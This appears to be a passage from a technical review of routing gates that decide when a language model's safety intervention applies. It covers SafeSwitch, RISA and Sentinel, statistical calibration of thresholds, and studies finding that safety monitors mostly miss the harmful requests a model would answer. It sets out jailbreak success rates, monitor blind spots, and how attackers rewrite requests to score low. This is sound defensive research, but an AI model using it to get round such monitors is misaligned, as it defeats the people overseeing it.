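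The moving cutoff depends heavily on s_B when the base model is nearly as safe as the intervention. If the true s_B is 0.93 instead of 0.95, the correct cutoff is 0.35 instead of 0.48. Sampling 16 answers to a request can't measure s_B that precisely, because the standard error at s_B = 0.95 is about 0.05.

Some published gates use a single score and don't account for how bad each kind of error is. Kwon and colleagues chose zero as the cutoff for their refusal-direction score because it is the natural dividing line for a cosine and needs no tuning. Zero also gave the best balance of accuracy and F1 among the thresholds they tried, though they don't claim it is optimal in general. With this fixed cutoff, an operator who thinks harmful answers are 20 times as bad as needless refusals would get the same gate as one who thinks they are equally bad.

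### Multiplying harm by compliance

SafeSwitch, the method from Han and colleagues, is the closest of the published rules to the cost rule. The researchers took hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and fitted one boundary between safe and harmful requests and another between harmful requests that the model refused and ones that it answered. In the deeper layers, the two boundaries were almost at right angles. They therefore trained two small neural networks, one to estimate the probability that the instruction is harmful and the other to estimate the probability that the model will comply with it:

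p_unsafe = p_harmful × p_comply

If p_comply is the probability of compliance given that the request is harmful, the product equals r(1 − s_B), the probability that the base model gives a harmful answer. SafeSwitch turns on the refusal head when this product exceeds 0.5.

The refusal head changes only the last step of the calculation. A language model normally multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix T to get a score for every possible next token. SafeSwitch instead uses T + T_R, where T_R is a second matrix that Han and colleagues trained on explained refusals written by GPT-4. This makes the model more likely to refuse and to explain why. The hidden states stay the same, so the system doesn't have to process the prompt again.

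The harm network should read only the prompt, because its accuracy fell sharply when it also read generated text. The compliance network performed better after the model had written a few tokens, so SafeSwitch runs it after three. With this arrangement, the combined prediction reached an F1 score above 90% on Llama. The two-network design also beat a single network trained directly on harmful answers by at least 4 percentage points when both designs read only the prompt.

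The following averages cover four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A higher score is better in the last two rows.

| | Base model | Refusal head always on | SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 70.8% | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests answered, TrustLLM | 30.3% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 74.3 | 27.3 | 58.4 |
| General helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 34.2 | 14.2 | 31.2 |

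Harmful answers fell by 88% on SORRY-Bench and 68% on TrustLLM. The conference version of *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a reduction of about 80%. However, the researchers trained the refusal head on refusals of requests from the same two benchmarks. When they trained it only on TrustLLM, Llama with SafeSwitch answered 29.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 6.6% after training on both. That is still about half the base model's 58.1%, but an operator facing unfamiliar requests shouldn't expect an 80% reduction.

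The column for the always-on refusal head shows how the intervention performs without the gate. On SORRY-Bench, s_B is about 0.29 and s_I is about 0.98. If the score for harmless requests is the share the model answers, o_B is about 0.26 and o_I is about 0.73. With C_h = 20 and C_o = 1, the formula gives an average cutoff on r of about 0.033.

Han and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold because above it a harmful answer is more likely than a safe one, and they note that operators can change it. If the estimates are calibrated, 0.5 is very lenient. At s_B = 0.50, the product can't exceed 0.5 however high r is, so the refusal head never turns on, even though the base model would answer half of such harmful requests. The threshold probably worked on the benchmarks because the networks were trained on yes-or-no labels and mostly gave values near 0 or 1.

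Multiplying the two scores is a good idea even if 0.5 is the wrong threshold. In the earlier cost example, the two paths cost the same when r(1 − s_B) = 0.0275 − 0.0075r, which lies between 0.020 and 0.0275. With a fixed threshold of 0.025 on the product, the router would intervene above r = 0.05 when s_B is 0.50 and above r = 0.50 when s_B is 0.95, close to the cost rule's cutoffs. The match is this close partly because the intervention fails 2% of the time. With a fixed refusal, which never fails, the ideal threshold on the product would be 0.0475(1 − r), which approaches zero as a request becomes certain to be harmful.

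Either of SafeSwitch's two estimates can also be wrong. It missed harmful requests hidden among safe ones, and it flagged innocent questions about crime-themed games and films. In another case, it correctly recognised a harmful request but wrongly predicted that the model would comply. An unusual speaking style in the request may have caused this error.

### Comparing the score with a draft

RISA, the draft-checking method from Chang and colleagues, compares the prompt's risk score with two thresholds, τ_allow and τ_refuse. Its next step depends on whether the draft is a refusal.

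| Prompt's score | Draft is a refusal | Draft is an answer |
|---|---|---|
| At or below τ_allow | Regenerate with a guidance prompt | Preserve |
| Between the thresholds | Preserve | Preserve |
| At or above τ_refuse | Preserve | Replace with a fixed refusal |

RISA discards the score and keeps the draft if none of its hand-written patterns matches the prompt and the prompt's hidden state is too unlike the training data. It also keeps the original refusal if regeneration returns nothing. The researchers set both thresholds from error rates instead of from how serious each kind of error is.

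The cost rule is simpler once a draft exists. If the draft is an answer, the choice is between showing it and refusing, so s_B and o_B are both 0, while s_I and o_I are both 1. The cutoff is then C_o/(C_o + C_h), which is 1/21 (about 0.048) in the example.

The draft is also evidence about the request, so the risk needs updating before the comparison. For the request with r = 0.3 and s_B = 0.95, a harmful version would almost always have produced a refusal. With o_B = 0.05, the probability that the request is harmful, given that the model answered it, is

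(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.022

This is below 0.048, so the answer should stand. For the request with r = 0.1 and s_B = 0.50, the updated risk is 0.055, and a refusal should replace the answer. Both decisions match those of the rule applied before generation. RISA uses the prompt's score without this update, so it treats an answer from a very cautious model the same as one from a model that answers almost everything.

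The inequality flips when the draft is a refusal and the intervention is to regenerate it. Suppose the second attempt would still refuse 90% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones. Regenerating is then worthwhile only when the updated risk is below about 0.26.

Chang and colleagues point out that replacing a harmful answer with a fixed refusal is more reliable than regenerating a needless refusal. Replacement always produces a refusal, so RISA corrects every harmful answer for which it selects this action. Regeneration can fail because it depends on the same model that has just refused. If RISA selects regeneration for 90% of needless refusals and the second attempt succeeds 60% of the time, RISA corrects 54% of them.

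RISA checks whether the draft is a refusal, not whether its content is safe. If the check counts a partial refusal as a refusal, RISA can preserve a draft that declines a harmful request and then gives useful details.

### Predicting four behaviours at once

A gate can also estimate harm and refusal together. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each layer of these models updates the hidden state twice. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, then a small network called an MLP processes the result. Harmfulness was easier to read from the attention updates, while the MLP updates did more to push the assistants towards refusing. Post-training strengthened the MLPs' push in every pair but didn't consistently make harmfulness easier to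 read.

Sentinel takes two measurements, P and D, after the model has processed the prompt and before it writes anything. P measures how harmful the request appears in the attention updates. D measures how much the MLP updates raise the scores of typical refusal words relative to words that begin a compliant answer. A classifier takes P and D from several layers and assigns a probability to each of four behaviours. In the simplest version of the rule, Sentinel acts on the most likely behaviour by adding a reminder after the user's request.

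| Predicted behaviour | Probability | Request | Base model | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | p_J | Harmful | Answers | Safety |
| Correct refusal | p_R | Harmful | Refuses | None |
| Over-refusal | p_O | Benign | Refuses | Helpfulness |
| Benign answer | p_B | Benign | Answers | None |

If the four probabilities were calibrated, they would give every quantity about the base model used in the cost rule: r = p_J + p_R, s_B = p_R/(p_J + p_R) and o_B = p_O/(p_O + p_B). But Weng and colleagues drew their data from groups of at most 50 or 100 requests each, so the probabilities would need correcting before they could describe ordinary traffic, in which most requests are benign.

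A second version of the rule sets separate thresholds for jailbreak risk and over-refusal risk. A request can exceed both when the classifier can't distinguish between a harmful request that the model will answer and a benign one that it will refuse. Sentinel then takes a "conflict action", which the researchers select using validation data from four options: no reminder, a safety reminder, a helpfulness reminder, or a balanced reminder that combines both.

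The cost rule also works for four actions, since the gate can choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The table below compares Sentinel's results with those of applying one reminder to every request, averaged over eight models with 7 to 31 billion parameters.

| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Ordinary benign requests refused | Previously over-refused requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
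| No reminder | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| Safety reminder | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| Helpfulness reminder | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
| Balanced reminder | 45.73% | 0.13% | 76.70% |
| Sentinel, P only | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% |
| Sentinel, D only | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% |
| Sentinel, P and D | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% |

These averages suggest that the balanced reminder is a poor choice for a request that exceeds both thresholds. If the request is equally likely to be a jailbreak or a harmless request prone to over-refusal, and mishandling either is equally bad, the safety reminder has the lowest expected loss. If the harmless request is sufficiently more likely, the helpfulness reminder does. The balanced reminder is never the best of the three, whatever the probabilities or the relative severity of the two mistakes. Individual models could still respond differently from the average,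 as could any model given a request that is hard to classify.

The results are weak evidence of how often Sentinel would help ordinary users, because Weng and colleagues built two of the test groups from the base models' own failures. The jailbreaks had already succeeded without a reminder, and the models had already refused the over-refused requests, which is why the figures for no reminder are so bad. Even with Sentinel, the models refused more than half of the over-refused group.

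Using both signals seems to help, but part of the gain comes from having more measurements. The average of the three error rates was 30.3% with P and D together, 35.0% with D alone and 38.1% with P alone. When the researchers reduced each signal to a single number, the averages were 39.3%, 41.4% and 43.0%, respectively. In that simpler test, the combined version beat the better single signal on six of the eight models, and its average improvement across all eight was 1.5 percentage points. On Gemma 4 31B, no version met the researchers' safety and usefulness constraints, so the router added no reminders.

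Weng and colleagues selected each router by minimising the plain average of its jailbreak and over-refusal error rates, which gives the two mistakes equal weight. If the three test groups were the same size and a harmful answer were more than about seven times as bad as a needless refusal, giving every request the safety reminder would be better than using Sentinel as tuned. A fair comparison at a ratio of 20 to 1 would need a router selected with that weighting.

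### What each rule must compute before it can route

The rules differ most in how much of the answer must exist before the system can choose a path.

| Rule | What it computes for each request | Text generated before routing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | r, s_B and o_B, plus s_I and o_I if they vary between requests | None |
| SafeSwitch | Probability of harm and probability of compliance | Three tokens |
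| RISA | Risk score and refusal status of the draft | The whole draft |
| Sentinel | P and D at several layers, then four probabilities | None |

For a 300-token answer, SafeSwitch decides after three tokens. RISA can't show the user anything until all 300 tokens are generated, and regenerating the answer can double the wait. Sentinel decides earliest, but the model must then process the added reminder before it can answer. SafeSwitch and Sentinel read the base model's hidden states, so a company that can access a model only through another firm's service usually can't use either method. RISA also needs hidden states, except for prompts that match its hand-written patterns.

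None of the three published systems estimates how well its intervention will work on a given request. RISA doesn't need this estimate when it returns a fixed refusal, but it does when it regenerates. SafeSwitch turns on the refusal head without predicting whether it will succeed. Sentinel accounts for the effect of each reminder only when its designers select the routing rule. An operator could measure s_I and o_I separately for different kinds of request, such as direct requests and jailbreaks, and avoid using an intervention on the kinds where it tends to fail.

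## Setting the thresholds together

To use the cost rule, an operator has to say how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Many operators would find it easier to name an error rate they can accept, such as refusing at most 5% of benign requests, and then look for thresholds that meet it on labelled examples.

### A budget for false positives

The gated version of *REINS* uses the simplest method of this kind. It scans the thresholds that open the gate on at most 10% of the harmless prompts in the calibration data, and keeps the one that catches the largest number of harmful prompts.

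On new prompts, the gate for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters opened on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. For a model half that size, the figures were 98.7% and 4.7%.

The 10% is measured on the calibration data with no margin for sampling error, so the true rate could be higher. The budget also does not account for how rare harmful requests are. If the gate flagged 3.5% of benign requests and 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, it would flag about 35 benign requests for every harmful one.

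### RISA's two thresholds

RISA, the draft-checking method, needs two cutoffs on one score: τ_allow, at or below which it regenerates a refusal, and τ_refuse, at or above which it replaces an answer. Chang and colleagues set them with 350 labelled prompts, split into two halves. Each half has 100 harmful prompts and 75 benign ones that look harmful. The procedure has five steps:

1. On the first half, fit Platt scaling and the cutoff beyond which a prompt is too unlike the training data to score.
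2. Score the second half exactly as the running system would, hand-written patterns included, and drop any prompt that gets no score.
3. Sort the harmful scores and put τ_allow just below one near the bottom.
4. Sort the benign scores and put τ_refuse just above one near the top.
5. If τ_allow comes out above τ_refuse, reorder them.

The halves stay separate because a curve usually fits the examples it was estimated from better than new ones. Thresholds set on those examples would look more accurate than they are.

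The error level ε determines how far from the end of each list the thresholds go. With n₁ harmful scores and n₀ benign ones, the ranks are

k₁ = ⌊ε(n₁ + 1)⌋ and k₀ = ⌊ε(n₀ + 1)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose ε is 5% and every prompt gets a score. Then k₁ = ⌊5.05⌋ = 5 and k₀ = ⌊3.8⌋ = 3, so τ_allow goes just below the fifth-lowest harmful score and τ_refuse just above the third-highest benign score.

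A new harmful prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the 100 calibration prompts. It falls below the fifth-lowest score in 5 of those places, so its chance of landing in the allow region is at most 5/101, or 4.95%. By the same argument, a new benign prompt's chance of landing in the refuse region is at most 3/76, or 3.95%. This method, called split-conformal calibration, uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if they are badly calibrated.

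When the detector separates harmful from benign scores well, the thresholds come out in the wrong order, with τ_allow above τ_refuse. Suppose the fifth-lowest harmful score is 0.70 and the third-highest benign score is 0.55 (invented numbers). Then τ_allow would be about 0.70 and τ_refuse about 0.55, and a score of 0.60 would meet the conditions for both undoing a refusal and forcing one. RISA therefore swaps the values, setting τ_allow to about 0.55 and τ_refuse to about 0.70. Both action regions get smaller, so the two bounds still hold. Scores between the thresholds form a no-action interval, in which RISA keeps the draft.

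With ε at 5%, the three test models got these thresholds:

| Model | τ_allow | τ_refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Because the thresholds differ between models, the same score can lead to different decisions. At a score of 0.50, RISA would regenerate a refusal from Llama or Qwen3 but keep one from Qwen2.5. At 0.65, it would replace an answer from Qwen2.5 but keep one from Llama or Qwen3.

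Because these thresholds come from error rates alone, the cost ratio they imply depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If we ignore what the draft itself reveals and assume the score is calibrated for the mix of 100 harmful and 75 benign prompts, Llama's τ_refuse of 0.69 matches the cost rule when a needless refusal is about 2.2 times as bad as a harmful answer. Few operators would accept that ratio. In a service where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.0017, and the threshold matches the cost rule when a harmful answer is about 600 times as bad as a needless refusal.

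Chang and colleagues also tested setting the refuse threshold by hand. With τ_allow fixed at 0.15, they raised τ_refuse from 0.70 to 0.95. Llama's refusal rate on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 93% to 76%. On the two benign test sets, refusals fell by at most 3 percentage points for any model, so the higher threshold gave up a lot of safety for a small reduction in unnecessary refusals.

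Neither of RISA's bounds limits the number of harmful requests it misses. The allow bound limits how often RISA reopens the refusal of a harmful prompt, and the refuse bound concerns benign prompts. If the model answers a harmful prompt that scores below τ_refuse, the answer stands. On Do-Not-Answer, Llama answered 130 of the 200 prompts, and RISA replaced all but 9 of those answers. On the harmful half of XSTest, it kept 7 of Qwen3-4B's 27 answers.

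### Conformal risk control

RISA's calibration counts errors that either happen or don't. Conformal risk control extends the idea to any loss with a known maximum, such as the severity of a harmful answer. It needs a dial, λ, that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and turning the dial up must never increase the loss on any example. The procedure picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

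R̂(λ) is the average loss on n calibration examples, B is the largest possible loss and ε is the limit. The left side is the average loss over n + 1 examples if the next one has the largest possible loss. With 400 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 5%, the system can make up to 19 errors during calibration. The expected loss on a new example is then at most 5%.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses this to route between a primary model and a more careful guardian, which can be a second model or a person. The primary model scores every candidate answer. If no other answer scores within λ of the top-scoring answer, the system returns the top-scoring answer. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the answers within λ of the top score. A larger λ therefore sends more questions to the guardian.

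Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano as the primary model and the full GPT-4.1 as the guardian on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The loss was 1 if the guardian could answer correctly but the primary model's shortlist left out the correct answer. The researchers calibrated on 400 questions and tested on 284, over 30 random splits. The last column compares accuracy with that of a router that picks a model at random and costs the same.

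| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Gain over random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model only | 55.9% | $0.03 | |
| ε = 0.25 | 62.1% | $0.19 | −1.1 points |
| ε = 0.20 | 67.2% | $0.23 | +1.9 |
| ε = 0.15 | 71.4% | $0.30 | +2.9 |
| ε = 0.10 | 76.6% | $0.41 | +3.1 |
| ε = 0.05 | 80.6% | $0.52 | +1.6 |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | $0.62 | |

Accuracy stayed within every limit. At ε = 0.10, it was 6.7 points below the guardian's. But the gain over random routing was small, and at the loosest limit random routing did slightly better. The gain also shrank when the researchers replaced the nano model with the stronger GPT-4.1 mini.

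The limit is relative to the guardian, so a question that the guardian gets wrong adds nothing to the loss, even if the final answer is also wrong. If an operator measured a safety gate this way against an intervention that sometimes fails, the limit would not cap harm itself.

Overman and Bayati also ran an experiment closer to safety, using 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Each prompt has two existing responses, and the more helpful one is also the more harmful. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness and was told to ignore policy. The average safety loss stayed within all six limits, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, and the results beat a random mix of the two policies. However, the guardian was a rule that read the human severity labels, so it could always identify the safer response. A real gate doesn't have those labels, and it has to handle free text rather than choose between two finished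 responses.

To apply conformal risk control to a safety gate, an operator could let λ set how readily the gate intervenes and assign a loss of 1 to each harmful answer to a harmful request. The method requires that the loss never rise as the gate intervenes more often. A fixed refusal meets this condition because it can never add a harmful answer. Steering can break it by replacing a safe answer with a harmful one, as it did with the casino request.

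### Clopper–Pearson gates

Conformal risk control limits the average risk over possible calibration sets, so a single unlucky set can produce a gate whose risk exceeds the limit. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) aim for a limit that holds with a stated probability.

They use "safety" to refer to the quality of predictions, not to protection from harm. They route inputs between a large model (a random forest of 1,500 decision trees) and a small one (a single tree). An input is safe for the small model if that model's error exceeds the large model's by no more than a chosen tolerance. A gate scores each input before either model runs and sends high-scoring inputs to the small model. In a safety gate, the base model would replace the small model and the intervention would replace the large one.

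For each possible threshold, the researchers count the n calibration inputs that would go to the cheap model and the k of them that are unsafe. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p that solves

P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k) = δ

If the true unsafe rate were higher than the bound p, the probability of seeing k or fewer unsafe inputs would be below δ. With δ = 10% and no unsafe inputs out of 300, the bound is 0.76%. Three unsafe inputs would raise it to about 2.2%. The researchers choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit ε. If no threshold meets the limit, every input goes to the expensive model.

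Sometimes no threshold can work, however much data there is. Let q be the share of all inputs that are safe for the cheap model. At a given threshold, let a be the share of safe inputs that the gate sends there and b the share of unsafe ones. The unsafe share of what the cheap model receives is (1 − q)b / [(1 − q)b + qa], and this is at most ε only if

a/b ≥ (1 − q)(1 − ε) / (qε)

With q = 0.66 and ε = 0.20, the gate has to pass safe inputs at about 2.1 times the rate of unsafe ones. Uddin and colleagues met this requirement with a weak gate, which ranked a random safe input above a random unsafe one only 57% of the time, and sent 24% of inputs to the single tree instead of the forest. When they required the tree to be no worse than the forest, no threshold was valid, so every input went to the forest. With q = 0.82 and the same ε, the required ratio is only 0.88. Passing every input would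 meet the limit, because only 18% are unsafe.

The same thing can happen with harm. If the base model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000, it meets a limit of 1% without a gate. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, the gate would have to pass acceptable requests at about ten times the rate of the others, for example by passing 95% of acceptable requests and 9% of the others.

The stated probability is doubtful because the researchers try many thresholds on the same data without correcting for it. They cite fixed-sequence testing as justification, which allows repeated tests without a correction if testing stops at the first failure. But their algorithm starts at the lowest threshold, continues past every failure and accepts the first success. With ten independent tests, each with a 10% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Neighbouring thresholds share most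 of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but it can still exceed 10%. A valid version would start at a high threshold that sends the cheap model just enough inputs for a test, lower it step by step, and keep the last threshold that passed before a failure. Even so, Uddin and colleagues report that violations stayed under control across 35 datasets.

They also found that calibrating the gate's scores made little difference to routing. Cutting the expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 changed the share of inputs sent to the model that needs less compute by at most 2.5 percentage points.

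### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, a procedure from Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives the same type of guarantee and allows a search over many settings, including pairs of thresholds. It works as follows:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration labels. A candidate can be one threshold or a pair, such as one on r and one on s_B.
2. For each candidate, assume that its true error rate is above ε. Compute a p-value, which for yes-or-no errors is the probability of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly ε.
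3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, so that the chance of passing any bad candidate is at most δ.
4. Use any candidate that passes, for example the one with the fewest needless refusals.

With 400 calibration examples, a 5% limit and δ = 10%, a single candidate passes with up to 14 errors. If there are 20 candidates, the simplest correction divides δ by 20, and each candidate can then have at most 9 errors. Fixed-sequence testing keeps the allowance at 14 but has to stop at the first failure. Conformal risk control, which limits only the average, allows 19.

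Learn-then-Test doesn't require errors to fall as the gate becomes more cautious, so it also suits steering and other interventions that sometimes backfire. An operator could also use it to enforce two limits at once, by testing each pair of thresholds for harmful answers to harmful requests and for refusals of benign ones, and accepting only pairs that pass both tests.

The cost rule offers a way to avoid searching over pairs. Its cutoff on r already depends on s_B, and a single number, the ratio C_h/C_o, moves the whole curve. Raising the ratio lowers the cutoff for every value of s_B, so the gate only ever adds interventions. An operator can therefore tune both thresholds by tuning the ratio. Suppose the intervention is a fixed refusal and the system gives these numbers of harmful answers on 400 harmful requests (invented numbers):

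| C_h/C_o | Harmful answers | Average limit of 5% (up to 19) | 90% confidence of at most 5% (up to 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | Fails | |
| 10 | 27 | Fails | |
| 20 | 17 | Passes | Fails |
| 40 | 10 | Passes | Passes |

Conformal risk control selects 20, the smallest ratio that passes. Fixed-sequence testing starts at 40, fails at 20, and so selects 40. An operator who thinks a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal would have to accept extra refusals to get the stronger guarantee.

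### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it limits | Type of limit | Which requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive budget | Benign prompts flagged | None beyond the calibration data | Benign |
| RISA, τ_allow | Harmful prompts in the allow region | Average | Harmful, without abstentions |
| RISA, τ_refuse | Benign prompts in the refuse region | Average | Benign, without abstentions |
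| Conformal risk control | A loss that never rises with caution | Average | Any group the operator calibrates on |
| Clopper–Pearson gate | Unsafe inputs among those sent to the cheap model | High probability, if the search is valid | Only those sent to the cheap model |
| Learn-then-Test | Any loss, or several | High probability | Any group the operator calibrates on |

With small calibration sets, an average limit and a high-probability limit differ greatly. RISA's 5/101 is an average over all possible draws of 100 harmful prompts. If no scores tie and the thresholds need no reordering, a particular gate's true rate exceeds 5% in about 44% of draws and 7.8% in about 10%. For 90% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, τ_allow would have to be below the second-lowest harmful score instead of the fifth-lowest.

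If harmful requests become more common, a limit within one class still holds as long as each class looks the same as before, but a limit over the requests sent to one path doesn't. Take a gate that misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 4% of benign ones. When 1% of traffic is harmful, about 0.05% of the requests that reach the base model are harmful. With the same gate, when 10% of traffic is harmful, the figure is about 0.58%, about eleven times as high.

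RISA's bounds exclude abstentions, the prompts that get no score. If one of these is harmful and the model answers it, the answer stands.

Limiting the detector's errors does not limit how often the whole system gives harmful answers. The *REINS* gate missed about 2 of the 300 harmful prompts in its evaluation, yet the system gave harmful answers to 26.7% of them, or about 80. In at least 78 of those cases, the gate had flagged the prompt but the steering failed. An operator who wants to limit harmful answers has to run the whole system on the calibration prompts and count the harmful answers. No threshold could meet a 5% limit for this system, because steering every prompt still left 26.3% with harmful answers.

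### Shift and small calibration sets

All the guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the new request in among the calibration examples, no one could tell which one was new. New topics or new jailbreaks break this assumption. So does an attacker who rewrites a request until it scores low, and later measurements show how badly gates can fail in that case.

RISA's own tests show signs of a milder shift. Chang and colleagues set the support cutoff so that about 1% of calibration prompts would fall outside it. On the benign half of XSTest, 4% to 9% of prompts got no score, which suggests that they differ from the data used to build the probe. Llama answered 98 of these 100 prompts, and RISA wrongly replaced 12 of those answers (12%) with refusals, against a nominal error level of 5%. With so few prompts, chance could explain part of the gap, and the rate for the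 other two models was 5% to 6%.

The number of calibration examples also limits how low an error rate an operator can certify. RISA's ranks must be at least 1, so 75 benign prompts can't support an error level below 1/76, or about 1.3%. The table gives the smallest number of labelled examples needed for each limit, assuming the system makes no errors on them.

| Error limit | Average | 90% confidence |
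|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 23,025 |

The examples must come from the group that the limit covers. To certify with 90% confidence that at most 0.1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer, an operator needs at least 2,302 harmful requests, or about 3,900 if one of them gets a harmful answer. If the limit covers the requests left to the base model, the examples must be requests that the gate sends there, and every answer must be judged.

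## How detector errors become system errors

Running the whole system on labelled prompts measures its error rates but doesn't show where the errors come from. For that, an operator has to split the requests by the route the gate chose and count the failures on each route. Let d be the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, and f the share of benign requests that it flags. Then

- attack success rate = (1 − d)(1 − s_B) + d(1 − s_I)
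- over-refusal rate = (1 − f)o_B + f·o_I

In the first line, the first term covers harmful requests that the detector misses and the base model answers. The second covers harmful requests that the detector flags but the intervention fails to stop. In the second line, the first term covers benign requests that the detector does not flag but the base model refuses. The second covers benign requests that the detector wrongly flags and the intervention refuses.

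Each probability has to be an average over the requests that take that route. For example, s_B in the first line is the base model's safe-response rate on the missed requests, which can be very different from its rate on all harmful requests.

### One million requests

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. The detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones. On flagged requests, s_I is 0.98 and o_I is 0.60. On all benign requests, o_B is 0.05. Without the gate, the base model would comply with 20% of the harmful requests. The table gives two versions of the first row because the 20% is a rate over all harmful requests, and the rate for those the detector misses may differ.

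| Route | Requests | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, missed | 50 | 10 harmful answers at 20% compliance, 30 at 60% |
| Harmful, flagged | 950 | 19 harmful answers |
| Benign, not flagged | 989,010 | About 49,450 needless refusals |
| Benign, flagged | 9,990 | About 5,990 needless refusals |

The system gives 29 harmful answers if the base model complies with 20% of the harmful requests the detector misses, and 49 if it complies with 60%. The detector, the intervention and the base model's overall compliance are the same in both cases. At 20%, failed interventions cause about two thirds of the harmful answers, so a better detector would help little. At 60%, misses cause most of them, so improving the detector becomes the better use of effort.

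The base model would have refused 49,950 benign requests without the gate. The gate raises the total to about 55,440, adding about 5,500 needless refusals.

Without the gate there would be 200 harmful answers. The gate prevents 171 or 151 of them, and causes 32 or 36 needless refusals, respectively, for each one prevented. An operator who thinks a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal would be better off with no gate. Although the detector's error rates look good, only 8.7% of the flagged requests are harmful because harmful requests are so rare. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, the gate would cause only 3 to 4 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

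The figure of 5,500 added needless refusals also depends on which benign requests the detector flags. If the base model would have refused half of the 9,990 flagged benign requests anyway, the gate would add only about 1,000.

### Compliance among the missed requests

Let c be the base model's compliance rate on all harmful requests, and d_a the share that the detector flags among the requests that the model would answer. With H harmful requests in total, the number of harmful answers from misses is

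H·c·(1 − d_a)

This formula omits the detector's performance on requests that the base model would refuse, since missing one of those does no harm. Those requests still count toward d, the overall detection rate, and usually carry most of the weight in it because well-trained models refuse most harmful requests. The 60% case needs only a modest difference in detection rate between the two groups. If the detector catches 97.5% of the 800 requests that the model would refuse and 85% of the 200 that it would answer, overall detection is still 95%, but 30 of the 50 missed requests get a harmful answer.

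*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured detection separately for the two groups. The study took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and sampled eight responses to each from Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. A request counted as answered if at least one response complied. Each of the seven detectors used a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts, the same false positive rate as in the example.

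Karne tested each request in indirect, direct and blunt wordings. The table covers the direct wording, for which the model answered 71 of the 647 requests (11%). The last column is calculated from Karne's figures.

| Detector | Flagged, if the model refuses | Flagged, if the model answers | Share of misses that the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 30% |
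| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% | 25% |
| Linear probe | 84% | 35% | 33% |
| Attention probe | 97% | 68% | 57% |
| Latent Guard | 78% | 28% | 29% |

The first four detectors read only the text of the prompt, and the other three read Gemma's hidden states. For all seven, the model's compliance rate on missed requests is at least twice the overall rate of 11%, and for the attention probe it is about five times as high. The threefold gap in the traffic example is therefore realistic. The attention probe also shows that a good overall detection rate can be misleading, because it missed the fewest requests, about 40, but the model answered more than half of them.

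With the indirect wording, the model answered 53% of all requests and between 57% and 75% of the requests the detectors missed. The gap was smaller in relative terms, partly because the model already answered so many requests. Karne attributes much of the overlap to wording, since both the model and the detectors respond to how bluntly a request states its aim. Loosening the detectors' thresholds reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. With the indirect wording, the four text detectors on average caught refused requests 3.5 times as often as answered ones when they flagged 0.1% of benign prompts, and 1.7 times as often when they flagged 10%.

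Karne counts a request as "answered" if even one response in eight complies. An operator estimating 1 − s_B for the formula would instead average the share of harmful responses over the missed requests.

The method of labelling the responses can matter even more than the averaging. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested detectors on reworded harmful prompts with 15 open models. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and as an answer otherwise. For one detector that reads the hidden state just before the response begins, the median results were:

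- the model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and "answered" 68%;
- the detector flagged 94% of the refused prompts;
- it flagged 18% of the answered ones.

By these figures, about 97% of the detector's misses are prompts that the model answers. But when the researchers had 135 of the "answers" audited, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised responses, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Using 97% as the compliance rate in the formula could therefore overstate the harm about tenfold. The audit covered answered prompts in general, so the true rate among the misses could be higher or lower than 13 in 135.

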